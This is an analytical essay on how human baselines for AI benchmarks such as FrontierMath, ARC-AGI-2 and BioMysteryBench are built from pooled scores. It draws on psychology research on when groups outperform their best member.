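The formula can be tested on the competition by treating each team as one attempt. If every team had a 19% chance on every problem and the teams' successes were independent, the eight teams together would be expected to solve 1 − 0.81⁸, or 81%, of the problems, which is almost 19 of the 23. They solved 8, or about 35%. That is more than five standard deviations below the number the formula predicts, so bad luck cannot explain it. Two independent teams would have been enough to reach about 35%.

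Eight teams that averaged 19% on 23 problems produced about 35 correct answers in all, but those answers covered only eight problems. On average, more than four teams solved each of these eight, and no team solved any of the other fifteen. Most of the correct answers therefore duplicated another team's.

The main reason is that the problems differed in difficulty. Suppose a test has two problems and one person's average chance of solving them is 50%. If the chance is 50% on both problems, two people working separately will together solve 75% of the test on average. If one problem is certain to be solved and the other is impossible, any number of people will solve only half the test. If the chances are 90% and 10%, two people have a 99% chance of solving the easy problem and a 19% chance of solving the hard one, an average of 59%.

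Differences in difficulty always lower the combined score below the formula's figure, as long as everyone has the same chance on a given problem. For two people, the loss equals the variance of *p* across problems, because each problem stays unsolved with a chance of (1 − *p*)², and the average of a set of squares exceeds the square of their average by the variance of the set. In the last example the chances lie 0.4 above and below the average, so the variance is 0.16, and the formula's 75% falls to 59%. The arithmetic is longer for more people, but the reason is the same. A second or an eighth attempt adds little on a problem that somebody has almost certainly solved already, so making an easy problem easier raises the combined score less than making a hard problem harder by the same amount lowers it.

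Epoch AI published enough detail for a rough correction. The average team solved about half of the eight problems that needed only undergraduate knowledge, and the teams together solved six, or 75%. Of the other fifteen problems, the average team therefore solved about 0.4, or 2.5%, and the teams together solved two.

| Separate teams | Every problem at 19% | Eight problems at 50%, fifteen at 2.5% | Result of the competition |
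|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 34% | 29% | |
| 4 | 57% | 39% | |
| 8 | 81% | 47% | 35% |

Splitting the problems into two levels removes about three quarters of the error. Some of the rest probably comes from differences in difficulty within each level. If each team had a 50% chance of solving each of the eight easier problems, almost all of those problems should have been solved by at least one team, but all eight teams failed on two of them. Hoppe found the same effect on a small scale, since people remember some positions in a list of words better than others. The formula predicted his groups' results accurately once he accounted for the position of each word.

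People can also succeed on the same problems because they are alike. Most of the participants came from Boston's mathematical community, which has few specialists in analysis. The teams had the same tools, time limit and incentive to collect points in several areas. If they all lacked the same knowledge, they would all fail on the problems that needed it.

Differences between people have the opposite effect. Suppose a test has one topology problem and one number theory problem, and a topologist and a number theorist can each solve only the one in their own field. Each scores 50%, but together they score 100%, more than the formula's 75%. So adding a person with different knowledge raises a baseline much more than adding one with the same knowledge. Eight teams with different specialties might together have solved much more than 35%, but their average score would have been no higher.

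If a question's answer key is wrong, correct answers receive no credit, so adding people won't raise the score any more than it would on an impossible question. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, appeared in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If some of the 23 competition problems were among them, the teams and the model may have lost credit for correct answers.

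Separate runs of an AI model also tend to solve the same problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six of the 48 hardest problems and together solved eight. If the runs' successes had been independent, together they would have solved about eleven.

Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best AI score on FrontierMath was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The first figure already exceeds the combined human score of 35% in the competition, and the second exceeds even the doubtful 52%. Because of the corrections made in 2026, the recent scores and the human scores come from different versions of the test, but this is very unlikely to explain the gap between 94% and 52%. The choice between the average team and the combined score decided who won in spring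 2025, but it no longer mattered by autumn 2026, at least for problems of this kind and for people with 4.5 hours.

### ARC-AGI-2: a human score of 100%

The official human score on ARC-AGI-2 is the combined result of several people. ARC-AGI-2 is an earlier benchmark from ARC Prize, the foundation that also made the ARC-AGI-3 environments. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The tasks need no specialist knowledge.

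When it launched the test in March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed scores of 100% for the "human panel (at least 2 humans)" and 60% for the "human panel (average)" beside those of the AI systems. The best AI system listed scored about 4%, far below both.

The 100% came from how ARC Prize chose the tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of candidate tasks on 407 members of the public, who worked alone at computers for 90 minutes. Each person received $115 to $150, plus $5 for every task solved. About nine or ten people tried each task on average, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and ARC Prize kept a task only if at least two of them solved all or part of it within two attempts. This rule guaranteed that the share of tasks solved by at least two people would be 100%, however hard the candidate tasks were.

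The rule works well for ARC Prize's question, which was whether people without training can solve the tasks. An AI system's failure on a task cannot be excused by calling the task impossible. But the 100% is not any one person's score. Each participant tried only about 33 of the 1,848 test grids, and a typical participant failed more than a third of the grids they tried.

Some very hard tasks also pass the filter by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a task, there is a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will solve it. For a task that one person in five can solve, the chance is 62%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a critique of the leaderboard, makes this point and adds that more than 300 candidates had fewer than two solvers. That is far more than the average success rate would suggest. People succeeded in 62% of all attempts and made about seven attempts at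 each test grid. If all the grids had been equally hard and each had received seven attempts, only about 26 of the 1,848 would have had fewer than two solvers. As with FrontierMath, the failures were concentrated on the same items, though some grids may have had fewer attempts than others.

The human score for the older test, ARC-AGI-1, means something different. ARC Prize listed it at 98% in the same row as the 100%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that two people tried the original private tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved all of them. So the 98% is one person's score, and the 100% beside it is the result of a filter. Chollet and colleagues designed the newer test to be harder for people as well, but a reader of the table could easily conclude that people found it slightly easier.

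The average is also uncertain. The launch page gave 60%. Chollet and colleagues reported that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when the results are averaged by task. The critique estimated 53% or less for the tasks on which ARC Prize ranks AI systems, because an average of about 4.8 of the nine or ten testers had solved each one. All these figures count a task as attempted if a person looked at it for more than five seconds. Testers earned $5 per solution and had only 90 minutes, so they had good reason to skip difficult tasks quickly, and the averages probably understate what people could do if they had to try.

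By the time of the critique, GPT-5.2 had reached 52.9% at $1.90 per task, and a later comment on the critique reports 85% for Google's Gemini Deep Think. A score of 85% is above the average person's score in the study by any of the estimates, but 15 points short of the official human score. It is below "human level" only if that means the level ten people reach between them, with two attempts each, on tasks that ARC Prize selected because people had solved them.

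### BioMysteryBench: questions that five experts could not answer

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) divides a test in two using the combined results of several experts. The test has 99 questions about real biological data, such as which gene the experimenters had switched off in a set of samples, or which human organ a collection of cells came from. The question writers knew the answers from independent facts about the samples, not from another scientist's interpretation of the data, so a question can have a known answer even if no expert can find it. Anthropic asked up to five specialists to work out each answer from scratch. It called the 76 questions that at least one specialist solved "human-solvable". After removing four questions that turned out to be broken, it called the remaining 23 "human-difficult".

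Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the comparison, solved 30% of the 23 questions that the experts had failed to solve. Anthropic concluded that its models do as well as human experts, and on some questions better than a panel of five. The first claim is hard to assess because the post gives no average score for a single expert.

The formula can at least narrow the range for the average expert's score. Five experts together solved 76 of 99 questions, or 77%. If the questions were equally hard, and Anthropic assigned experts without regard to who was likely to succeed, each expert would have had a 25% chance of solving each question. Since the questions surely differ in difficulty, the true average must be higher than 25%, but it cannot exceed 77% unless unusually few experts succeeded on the questions with the most attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 77.4% of the human-solvable questions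 and 23.5% of the human-difficult ones, or about 65% of the whole test. That is below the experts' combined score and may be above or below the average expert's.

Dividing the questions into two sets also decides part of the comparison beforehand. By definition, the panel scores 100% on the 76 human-solvable questions and 0% on the 23 human-difficult ones, so a model can't beat it on the first set or lose to it on the second. Which questions count as human-difficult also depends partly on which five people were on the panel. If one specialist in five can solve a question, all five members of a panel will miss it 33% of the time, so another panel would probably solve some of the 23. The models' successes on these questions were not very stable either. Anthropic ran each model five times on every question. Of the human-difficult questions that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 44% only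 once or twice, compared with 9% of the human-solvable ones.

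## Discussion: how a group adopts a correct answer

A team has no answer key, so it can fall short of its members' combined score. If just one member has the right answer, the team gets the point only if she speaks up and the others come to agree with her. The more often that happens, the more a human baseline of single experts understates what a team can do.

### The conditions for a demonstration

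In a well-known trick question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05. Suppose one member of a team of four has worked this out and the other three think the ball costs 10 cents. She should be able to convince them, because the problem meets all four conditions for a demonstrable answer that Laughlin and Ellis set out in 1986.

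| Condition | In the bat and ball problem |
|---|---|
| The group agrees on a system of reasoning | All four accept arithmetic |
| The available information is enough to derive the answer | The question gives the total and the difference |
| The members who are wrong know enough to recognise the right answer when they see it | They can add $1.05 and 5 cents |
| The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it | She can point out that a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20 |

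Each condition can fail. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, mention probability problems on which experts long disagreed, so that arguments for the textbook answer persuaded ordinary people no better than arguments against it. They also cite an experiment in which discussion made 13-year-olds' answers worse. The problem required distinguishing ordinary speed from speed of rotation, which the children had probably never learned to do.

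A group may also have enough information between its members to find the correct answer when no single member does. *Learning While Deciding in Groups* (Tindale and Winget, 2017) describes a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus that researchers have since repeated hundreds of times. Every member received all the facts favouring a worse option but only some of the more numerous facts favouring a better one. The groups talked mostly about what everybody already knew and rarely pooled enough of the other facts to see which option was better. When every member had all the facts, groups easily found the better option. A team of specialists who each hold part of the evidence risks the same failure, although Tindale and Winget point out that such an uneven distribution of information is not typical of most group decisions.

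Outside the laboratory, people also have reasons to keep quiet. Nate Meikle, a business professor quoted in the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), says that someone may want the right answer but want to please the boss more. Groups of students who have just met have no boss, so experiments with them may overstate how readily a group adopts a junior employee's right answer.

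### Truth wins and its rivals

Researchers describe group discussion with simple rules that predict the group's final answer from the answers its members held beforehand. Under "truth wins", the group adopts the right answer if one member has it. Under "truth supported wins", at least two members need to have it, since one person cannot overcome the others' doubts. Under a majority rule, the group adopts the answer most members held at the start. Tindale and Winget expect groups to follow one of the truth rules when an answer is demonstrable, and the majority (or the largest faction) when it is not.

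The three rules make very different predictions. The table gives the share of five-person groups that would get a problem right under each rule if every member had the same chance of solving it alone and members succeeded independently. The truth-wins column uses the formula that Lorge and Solomon applied to Shaw's puzzles.

| One person's chance | Truth wins (at least one of five) | Truth supported wins (at least two) | Majority (at least three) |
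|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 8% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 26% | 6% |
| 50% | 97% | 81% | 50% |
| 70% | nearly 100% | 97% | 84% |

Majority rule helps when most people are right and hurts when most are wrong. On a problem that one person in five can solve, a group that votes does much worse than one person alone, while a group that adopts the correct answer whenever a member finds it does more than three times as well as one person. The choice of rule therefore matters most on hard problems, which are the ones test designers now pick to challenge AI systems.

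Real groups follow none of these rules perfectly. Collins's *Group deliberation* describes a 1938 experiment by Thorndike in which people answered questions alone and then in groups. When most members of a group had answered correctly alone, the group still answered incorrectly about one time in five.

### The card puzzle

The largest gain from discussion that psychologists regularly cite comes from the selection task, a puzzle Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The question is which cards you need to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, but turning it over is useless because the rule allows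 any letter behind an even number.

Moshman and Geil (1998) gave the puzzle to university students. Trouche and colleagues report that 10% to 20% solved it alone and 70% to 80% solved it when they discussed it in small groups. The groups had five or six members. The answer is hard to find but easy to demonstrate, so truth wins should apply. If one student in ten can solve the puzzle alone, truth wins predicts that 41% of groups of five and 47% of groups of six will solve it. If one in five can, it predicts 67% and 74%.

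Whether discussion helped more than truth wins predicts therefore depends on how many students can solve the puzzle alone. If 20% can, the formula nearly accounts for the groups' success, but if 10% can, its prediction is about 30 percentage points too low. Tindale and Winget put the usual solution rate at 10% or less, which makes the larger gap more likely. Truth wins would predict the groups' 75% success rate only if 21% to 24% of students could solve the puzzle alone. Even if 20% could, the other two rules would fall far short of 75%, with truth supported wins predicting at most 34% and a majority rule at most 6%.

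If discussion did add something, some groups must have solved the puzzle even though none of their members could solve it alone. One student may see that the 4 is useless while another sees that the 7 matters, as in Lorge and Solomon's two-stage model. Later experiments found smaller gains, from 9% to 50% in Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) and from 20% to 63% in Mercier and colleagues (2016).

### What one argument can do

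A high success rate in groups does not prove that the members understood one another's arguments. They may have followed the person with the right answer because she was the most confident. Trouche and colleagues tested this by presenting the argument without the person.

In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved the bat and ball problem and two similar ones. After each answer, the student read a short justification by an earlier participant for either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. The justifications were about equally long and contained no phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess". Students who were wrong and read an argument for the right answer switched to it in 18 of 40 cases (45%). Students who were right and read an argument for the wrong answer switched in none of 35 cases.

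An argument that persuades only 45% of the people who read it can still produce truth wins. Suppose that the one correct member of a team of four explains her answer once, and that each of the other three has a 45% chance of accepting it, independently of the others. The chance that all three accept it is only 9%, but the chance that at least one does is 83%, and then at least two people are arguing for the right answer. If nobody who holds the right answer abandons it, it can only gain supporters as the discussion continues.

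Trouche and colleagues then gave 215 people online a harder problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. Most people reply that it's impossible to tell without knowing whether Linda is married. The correct answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she is not, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

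Nineteen people gave the right answer for the right reason, while 166 chose the tempting answer for the usual reason. After reading one argument, 65 of the 166 (39%) changed their minds, and 62 of these could then justify the new answer themselves. None of the 19 changed theirs. People who had been more confident in the wrong answer were no harder to persuade. Of the more confident half, 42% switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference that chance could easily explain.

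Trouche and colleagues also tested whether people were responding to the argument's logic or just to how it sounded. They changed the question so that "cannot be determined" became the right answer, then showed people the same argument for "yes", which was now invalid. Only 1 of the 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded. Another version replaced the hand-picked arguments with ones drawn at random from those participants had written. Of the people who were wrong, 49% switched, so ordinary participants' explanations could persuade people without an expert's editing.

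### Truth wins in groups that met

Trouche and colleagues also gave the problem about Linda to 98 students at the University of Neuchâtel, first individually and then in groups of three to five. Excluding three groups left 87 students in 22 groups. Of these students, 19 (22%) solved the problem alone, and 14 of the 22 groups (64%) solved it together.

With groups of about four, truth wins predicts 63%, which matches the result almost exactly, but partly by accident, because two differences from the prediction cancelled out. Only 11 groups included someone who had solved the problem alone, when the formula would suggest about 14. All 11 adopted the right answer, and three more groups found it although every member had started with "cannot be determined". From the overall percentages alone, the researchers would have concluded that discussion only spread answers that somebody already had.

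In five of the 11 groups, a single student with the right answer persuaded colleagues who had all agreed on the same wrong one. Neither majority rule nor "truth-supported wins", in which a correct member needs at least one supporter, could produce that result. In four of the 11 groups, a member who was wrong was more confident than any member who was right, but the group still adopted the right answer.

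One of the excluded groups included a student who had found the right answer, but the group ended up arguing that "married" and "not married" do not cover everyone, since widowers and people in civil unions may fit neither. Trouche and colleagues left it out because the students had understood the logic but rejected the premise. Counting that group as a failure would give "truth wins" 11 successes in 12, which hardly changes the conclusion.

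Students whose groups agreed on the right answer did not always fully understand it. Afterwards, the students worked alone on two new problems, one with the same structure and one altered so that "cannot be determined" was correct. Of the 55 students whose groups had reached the right answer, 31 solved both. The other 24 could not reliably do the same reasoning alone. A team's test score is therefore better evidence of what the team can do than of what each member can later do alone.

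Among 151 French ten-year-olds given simpler arithmetic, groups adopted the correct answer in 14 of the 15 discussions of two problems in which at least one child had already been right. The result was different for a third problem, about a stamp collector, for reasons related to confidence.

### When a group beats its best member

Under truth wins, a group can do better than its best member across a whole test, because different members solve different problems. On a single problem, it can only match the member who does best on that problem. To test whether cooperation can help a group beat that member, researchers need a task in which people make a series of choices and can improve on one another's choices.

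Laughlin, who described the four conditions, and three colleagues used such a task in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006). Ten letters stand for ten numbers in a secret code, which the solver tries to crack in as few trials as possible. On each trial, the solver proposes an equation in letters, such as A + B, receives the answer in letters, guesses what one of the letters stands for, and learns whether the guess is right. If the answer to A + B is C, the solver learns only that C stands for a larger number than A or B, so choosing equations well saves many trials.

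*Three-person groups best for problem-solving* (Jarrett, 2006) describes a study of 760 students in which Laughlin and colleagues compared groups of two, three, four and five with the best of the same number of people working alone. Pairs did no better than the best of two individuals. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals and proposed more complex equations.

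This is a strong advantage in the strictest sense, because the groups are compared with the best individual, picked after the test. The best individual's score tends to rise with the number of people, but groups of four and five did not differ from groups of three, so the larger groups probably had a smaller lead over the best individual.

Jarrett reports the researchers' conclusion that groups of three use staff most efficiently. The conclusion applies to the kind of problem they studied, and they asked for tests on others. It also concerns speed, which can level off even while the chance of finding any solution keeps rising with each extra person. A baseline for a test that most experts fail may still need more than three people.

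An earlier experiment gave a less impressive result. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) asked groups of four and sets of four people working alone to work out an unknown rule from examples that fit it. The groups proposed correct rules about as often as the second-best of four individuals, and avoided implausible rules about as well as the best individual.

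Demonstrability helps explain why the groups were better at rejecting wrong rules than at recognising the right one. Suppose the examples are 2, 4 and 8. Anyone can disprove "odd numbers" by pointing to the 4. But "even numbers", "powers of two" and "numbers below ten" all fit, so the examples cannot prove which rule is right. Laughlin and Ellis's second condition is therefore not met for recognising the right rule.

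The second-best member's score is also roughly what a group would get under "truth supported wins", where the group adopts a correct answer only if at least two members have it. Suppose that anyone who can solve a hard problem can also solve all the easier ones. The second-best member then solves every problem that at least two members can solve, so the group would match that member's score. If one correct member were enough, the group would match its best member, who solves every problem that anyone in the group can solve.

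Groups with more evidence disagreed more. They settled disagreements less often by voting and more often by taking turns, and they proposed more rules that no member had suggested alone, though very few of these were correct. In a second experiment with more time and a different amount of evidence, the groups matched the best individual on both measures but did not do better. Laughlin and Ellis's fourth condition includes time, so a tight limit may have held the first groups back, but the second experiment can't separate the effect of time from that of evidence because it changed both. Letters-to-numbers problems let groups choose their own evidence and give a definite verdict on each guess, which probably made cooperation more useful.

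### Confidence against argument

People who are right are often also more confident, so a group that follows its most confident member will often do well. Only when that member is wrong can we tell whether the group is following confidence or argument. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), in *The social influence of confidence in group decision making*, had pairs solve several kinds of problem, including easy mathematical ones, where arguments ought to decide the answer. In all 24 pairs whose more confident member was right, the pair gave that member's answer. In 12 pairs the more confident member was wrong, and 7 of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

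With so few pairs, the true share could be from about 28% to 85%. Even the lower figure would be a considerable process loss on problems with demonstrable answers. *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* (Aramovich and Larson, 2013) reports similar results and identifies one cause. During discussion, confidence influenced people's preferences more than correctness did. A member who alone had the right answer often kept it to herself if she was unsure of it, so the group could not evaluate her argument.

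Trouche and colleagues reply that some of these people may not have known the answer. A person who guesses on a multiple-choice question will sometimes be right, but she will probably have little confidence and can't demonstrate that her answer is correct, so Laughlin and Ellis's fourth condition is not met. If the group then chooses a more confident member's wrong answer, it hasn't rejected a correct argument, because nobody had one. In their own experiments, Trouche and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the person also justified it correctly, except in the first experiment, where people had to produce the answer without options to choose from.

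The same problem affects any human baseline built from multiple-choice scores. Suppose five people with no knowledge of a subject each pick one of four options at random. On a long test, at least one of them would be right on about 76% of the questions, so their combined score would be about 76%. As a team, with nobody able to show which guess is right, they would score about 25%. The shortfall would look like a huge process loss, but it would consist entirely of lucky guesses counted in the combined score. Experts guess less often, but they do guess on hard questions, and GPQA has four options per question.

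The reply about guessing does not apply to the stamp collector problem. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many people answer €10 because they think buying it back at a higher price cancels the first gain. The ten-year-olds who got this right had usually added up the payments properly rather than guessed. Yet only 8 of the 13 groups with a correct member adopted the right answer. In seven groups, the most confident child did not have the right answer, and only four of those groups ended up with it. On the other two problems, groups in that position were right 11 times out of 12.

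Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children could show how to get 20 but not what was wrong with 10. Adults have the same difficulty. Johnson and Torcivia found in 1967 that pairs of adults often adopted confidently held wrong answers on a similar problem. In another experiment, the share of undergraduates who gave the tempting answer fell from 46% to 12% when the story was changed so that the collector traded two different objects. To demonstrate an answer, the person who is right may therefore need to explain why the others' answer seemed convincing, as well as derive the correct one. An expert who has never made the mistake may find that explanation harder than one who has.

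Discussion does the most damage when group members share the same mistaken reasoning. Tindale and Winget describe experiments on the probability of two things happening together. Rain and strong wind tomorrow cannot be more likely than rain, yet people often judge that they are. On problems that tempted people into this error, groups made it more often than individuals did, and members who made it had more influence than members who avoided it. On similar problems without the temptation, groups made fewer errors than individuals. When members share a wrong intuition, they use it to judge each other's answers, so a lone member who is right has to argue against the standard the others are applying.

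## How often interacting teams beat their best member

Most experiments on teams use a single task, such as a card puzzle or a letter code, so they can't show how often teams beat their best member across tasks. To measure this, Hu and colleagues in *The Task Space* gave 20 tasks to people from the same pool under the same conditions. Teams almost always did better than a randomly chosen member of a nominal group of the same size, but they beat the group's best member in only about a quarter of the comparisons.

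### One experiment with 20 tasks

Hu and colleagues collected 102 tasks from published experiments and had 121 online workers rate them on features such as whether a task has an objectively correct solution. Each rating is an average between 0 and 1. The researchers then picked 20 tasks that differed widely, including unscrambling words, typing, writing advertisements, moral reasoning and Whac-a-Mole, and built easy, medium and hard versions of each. In the hard version of the word-forming task, for example, the letters made fewer valid words.

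Of the 1,231 participants, 193 worked alone, and the rest formed 134 teams of three and 106 teams of six. Each person or team did five of the tasks, at all three levels of difficulty. The 20 tasks, three levels and two team sizes gave 120 conditions for comparing teams with people working alone.

For each team, the researchers randomly drew a nominal group of the same size from the people who had done the same version of the task alone. The team's advantage is its score divided by the score of one member of that group. Suppose three people working alone form 20, 25 and 30 words, and a team of three forms 33. Against the best member, the ratio is 33/30, or 1.10, which is a strong advantage. Against a random member, it is 1.65, 1.32 or 1.10, and 1.36 on average. A ratio below 1 means that the team did worse than that member.

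Teams beat a random member on 19 of the 20 tasks and in 93% of the conditions, but they beat their best member on 5 tasks and in 26% of the conditions. Team performance ranged from about three times worse than the best member's to 60% better.

The researchers in this experiment chose each team's best member in hindsight, as whoever scored highest on the task itself. That makes the test harder for larger teams. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of six people is expected to score 1.27 standard deviations above the average, compared with 0.85 for the best of three.

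The figure of 26% also depends on the choice of tasks. It would have been higher with more word puzzles and lower with more reflex tests. Hu and colleagues chose the tasks for variety and do not present them as representative of tasks in general. So the experiment shows that a strong advantage is much rarer than a weak one, but it can't show how often teams beat their best member at work.

A researcher who had studied only one of these tasks could have reached almost any conclusion. Teams had a strong advantage at forming words. At typing, they beat a random member but not the best one. Results from Whac-a-Mole and a test of judging how dots move suggested that teams have no advantage. Difficulty had no consistent effect. Harder versions increased small teams' lead over a random member at assigning students to rooms but reduced teams' advantage in Whac-a-Mole. Whether larger groups did better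 also depended on the task, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

### Which tasks favour teams

Hu and colleagues then tried to predict a team's advantage from the ratings, team size, difficulty and combinations of two features. They used a linear regression that shrinks the weights of features that don't help, fitted it to 15 tasks and tested it on the other five.

On those five tasks, the model's prediction of the ratio between a team's performance and its best member's was typically off by 0.28. A model based on an influential older system for sorting group tasks into types was off by 0.37, no better than a model that ignored the task. The new model's squared error was 43% lower, which fits the statement in MIT Sloan's *How can managers best design teams and tasks?* (2026) that the nature of the task accounts for about 40% to 43% of the variance in the outcome.

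An error of 0.28 is still large when the question is whether a ratio is above or below 1. If the model predicts 1.1, meaning the team narrowly beats its best member, the true ratio could easily be 0.8 or 1.4. The model was also tested on only five tasks, and its error might have been smaller or larger on another five.

To see which features mattered most, the researchers scrambled one feature's ratings at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Scrambling demonstrable correctness increased the error by about 20% for the comparison with the best member and about 15% for the comparison with a random one, more than scrambling any other feature. Demonstrable correctness combines seven ratings, several of them taken from Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, such as whether other people would accept a right answer once someone explained it. Scrambling seven related ratings together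 probably increases the error more than scrambling a single one, so the method somewhat favours this feature.

The need for creative thinking came next, at just over 10%, and was also associated with a larger team advantage. This seems to contradict MIT Sloan's report that individuals tended to beat teams on more creative or open-ended tasks. Most of the conflict disappears when creative tasks with checkable answers, such as forming words, are separated from those without, such as writing advertisements.

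Two features had smaller effects. Teams gained more when they could split a task into separate parts, and less when people could not be sure that a solution would work. Teams had one of their largest advantages in unscrambling words, where everyone can recognise the answer, and one of their smallest in moral reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that groups handle uncertainty inefficiently, perhaps because they tend to discuss what everybody already knows.

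A 2022 review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues compared 21 studies of "collective intelligence", a group's ability to do consistently well on many kinds of task. Groups showed this ability only on well-structured tasks, which have a reliable procedure for reaching a solution and either answers that people can verify or several options to choose from. On ill-structured tasks, a group's result on one task did not predict its result on another. If a team serves as the human baseline, its score on one set of mathematics problems should therefore help to predict its score on another set, but probably not how well it would choose a research topic.

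Researchers still disagree about the structure of this ability. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a three-part model of memory, attention and reasoning. Both reviews examine how consistently groups perform, though, and a group can perform consistently well without ever beating its best member.

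Hu and colleagues assigned people to tasks at random but did not vary the features of the tasks, which is the main weakness of the evidence on demonstrable correctness. Word puzzles differ from moral dilemmas in many ways besides having checkable answers, such as being easier to divide among several people and not touching on anyone's values. A direct test would keep the task the same and change only how easily people can check an answer. Some teams could form English words with a dictionary, while others formed words in a language they barely knew, without one. If checking is what matters, the teams with the dictionary should gain more over their best member.

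### Beating one member or all of them

Psychologists have long reported that people who meet to produce ideas come up with fewer than the same number of people working separately (a nominal group). Yet in *The Task Space*, teams thinking of ways to sort foods into categories produced, on average, 1.6 times as many ideas as the best member of a nominal group.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Earlier researchers usually compared the team's total with the combined ideas of everyone in the nominal group, after removing duplicates. Hu and colleagues compared the team with one person. Suppose three people working alone list 10, 8 and 6 categories, which make 18 after 6 duplicates are removed. A team that does 1.6 times as well as the best of them lists 16. It has a strong advantage, but it lists fewer categories than its members would have listed separately.

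The result also depends on how much the three people's lists overlap. With 10 duplicates instead of 6, the combined list would have 14 categories, fewer than the team's 16. Hu and colleagues mention a stricter standard, under which a team of *n* people has to produce *n* times as much as the best individual. To meet it, every member would have to contribute as much as the best person without repeating anyone else's ideas. Teams produced 1.6 times as much as the best individual, well short of this standard. If that ratio held for teams of three, each member would have contributed on average about half as much as the best person produced alone, and for teams of six about a quarter.

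The right comparison depends on what an employer would do without the team. If she would hire one person, she should compare the team with the best candidate she could find, but if she would pay three people anyway, she should compare it with what the three would produce separately. Hu and colleagues add that in a very competitive market, even a small lead over the best individual may be worth the cost of a team.

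On a test with an answer key, the combined score measures the members' separate output. The five experts in the first section solved 12 problems as a team, more than any of them solved alone but fewer than their combined score of 15.

### Three verdicts on room assignment

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers shows that the winner can also depend on how success is measured. Almaatouq and colleagues asked people to assign students to rooms in a hall of residence. Each pairing of student and room was worth a known number of points, and the aim was to maximise the total while obeying rules such as "B and E must be neighbours". The simplest version had six students, four rooms and two rules, while one complex version had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. Because a computer can find the best possible solution, the researchers could score every answer as a percentage of the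 maximum.

In the first phase, 1,200 people did five such tasks alone. In the second phase, 828 of them did five new tasks, ranging from very simple to very complex, in random order and with ten minutes for each. After removing incomplete data, the researchers had 196 teams of three and 234 individuals. Team members could send each other text messages and move different students at the same time.

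The researchers formed nominal groups of three from people who had worked alone. They compared the teams with four kinds of member from these groups: one picked at random, and the highest-scoring, fastest and most efficient members in the first phase.

| Measure | Teams of three compared with selected members of nominal groups |
|---|---|
| Quality (share of the maximum score) | Better than a random member, slightly worse than the highest-scoring member |
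| Speed (time until the answer was submitted) | On the most complex task, as fast as the fastest member |
| Efficiency (quality divided by time) | On the most complex task, better than every selected member; on simple tasks, considerably worse |

Teams therefore had a strong advantage in efficiency on the hardest task, but only a weak one in quality. The person with the highest earlier score is the better choice when the goal is the best possible plan, and the team is better when the problem is complex and a workable plan is urgent.

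*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites the experiment for the claim that on complex tasks, team performance "almost always beats individual high-achiever". That is true of efficiency on the most complex task, but the highest-scoring individuals still produced better answers than the teams.

The efficiency measure mostly reflects time. Average scores fell only from about 95% on the simplest task to 85% on the hardest, while the average time tripled from two minutes to six. A team that scores 84% in five minutes earns 16.8 points per minute, which beats the 15 earned by a person who scores 90% in six minutes. The measure also counts elapsed time rather than total working time. A three-person team that takes five minutes uses 15 minutes of paid work, which costs far more than the six minutes used by the person working alone.

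The differences in quality were small. Teams scored about 0.13 standard deviations above a random member and about 0.08 below the member with the best record (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.159), so that member was only about 0.2 better than a random one. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three people picked in hindsight would be about 0.85 standard deviations above average, or somewhat less here because the researchers drew each nominal group from people of similar skill. Teams would therefore have lost by much more to a best member picked in hindsight. In *The Task Space*, teams assigning rooms also beat a random member but not the best one.

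Teams that work together in a different way may not even beat the average person on the hardest problems. In *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) gave room-assignment problems to 85 people, mostly students, who worked alone or in groups of three on video calls. On simple problems, the groups scored 100% and the individuals 94%. On complex ones, the groups scored 90% and the individuals 94%. This is the opposite of the expected pattern, but it is weak evidence. Each group condition had only 21 people, or seven teams, and the analysis counted team members as separate results. Even on that basis, the difference on complex problems was not statistically significant.

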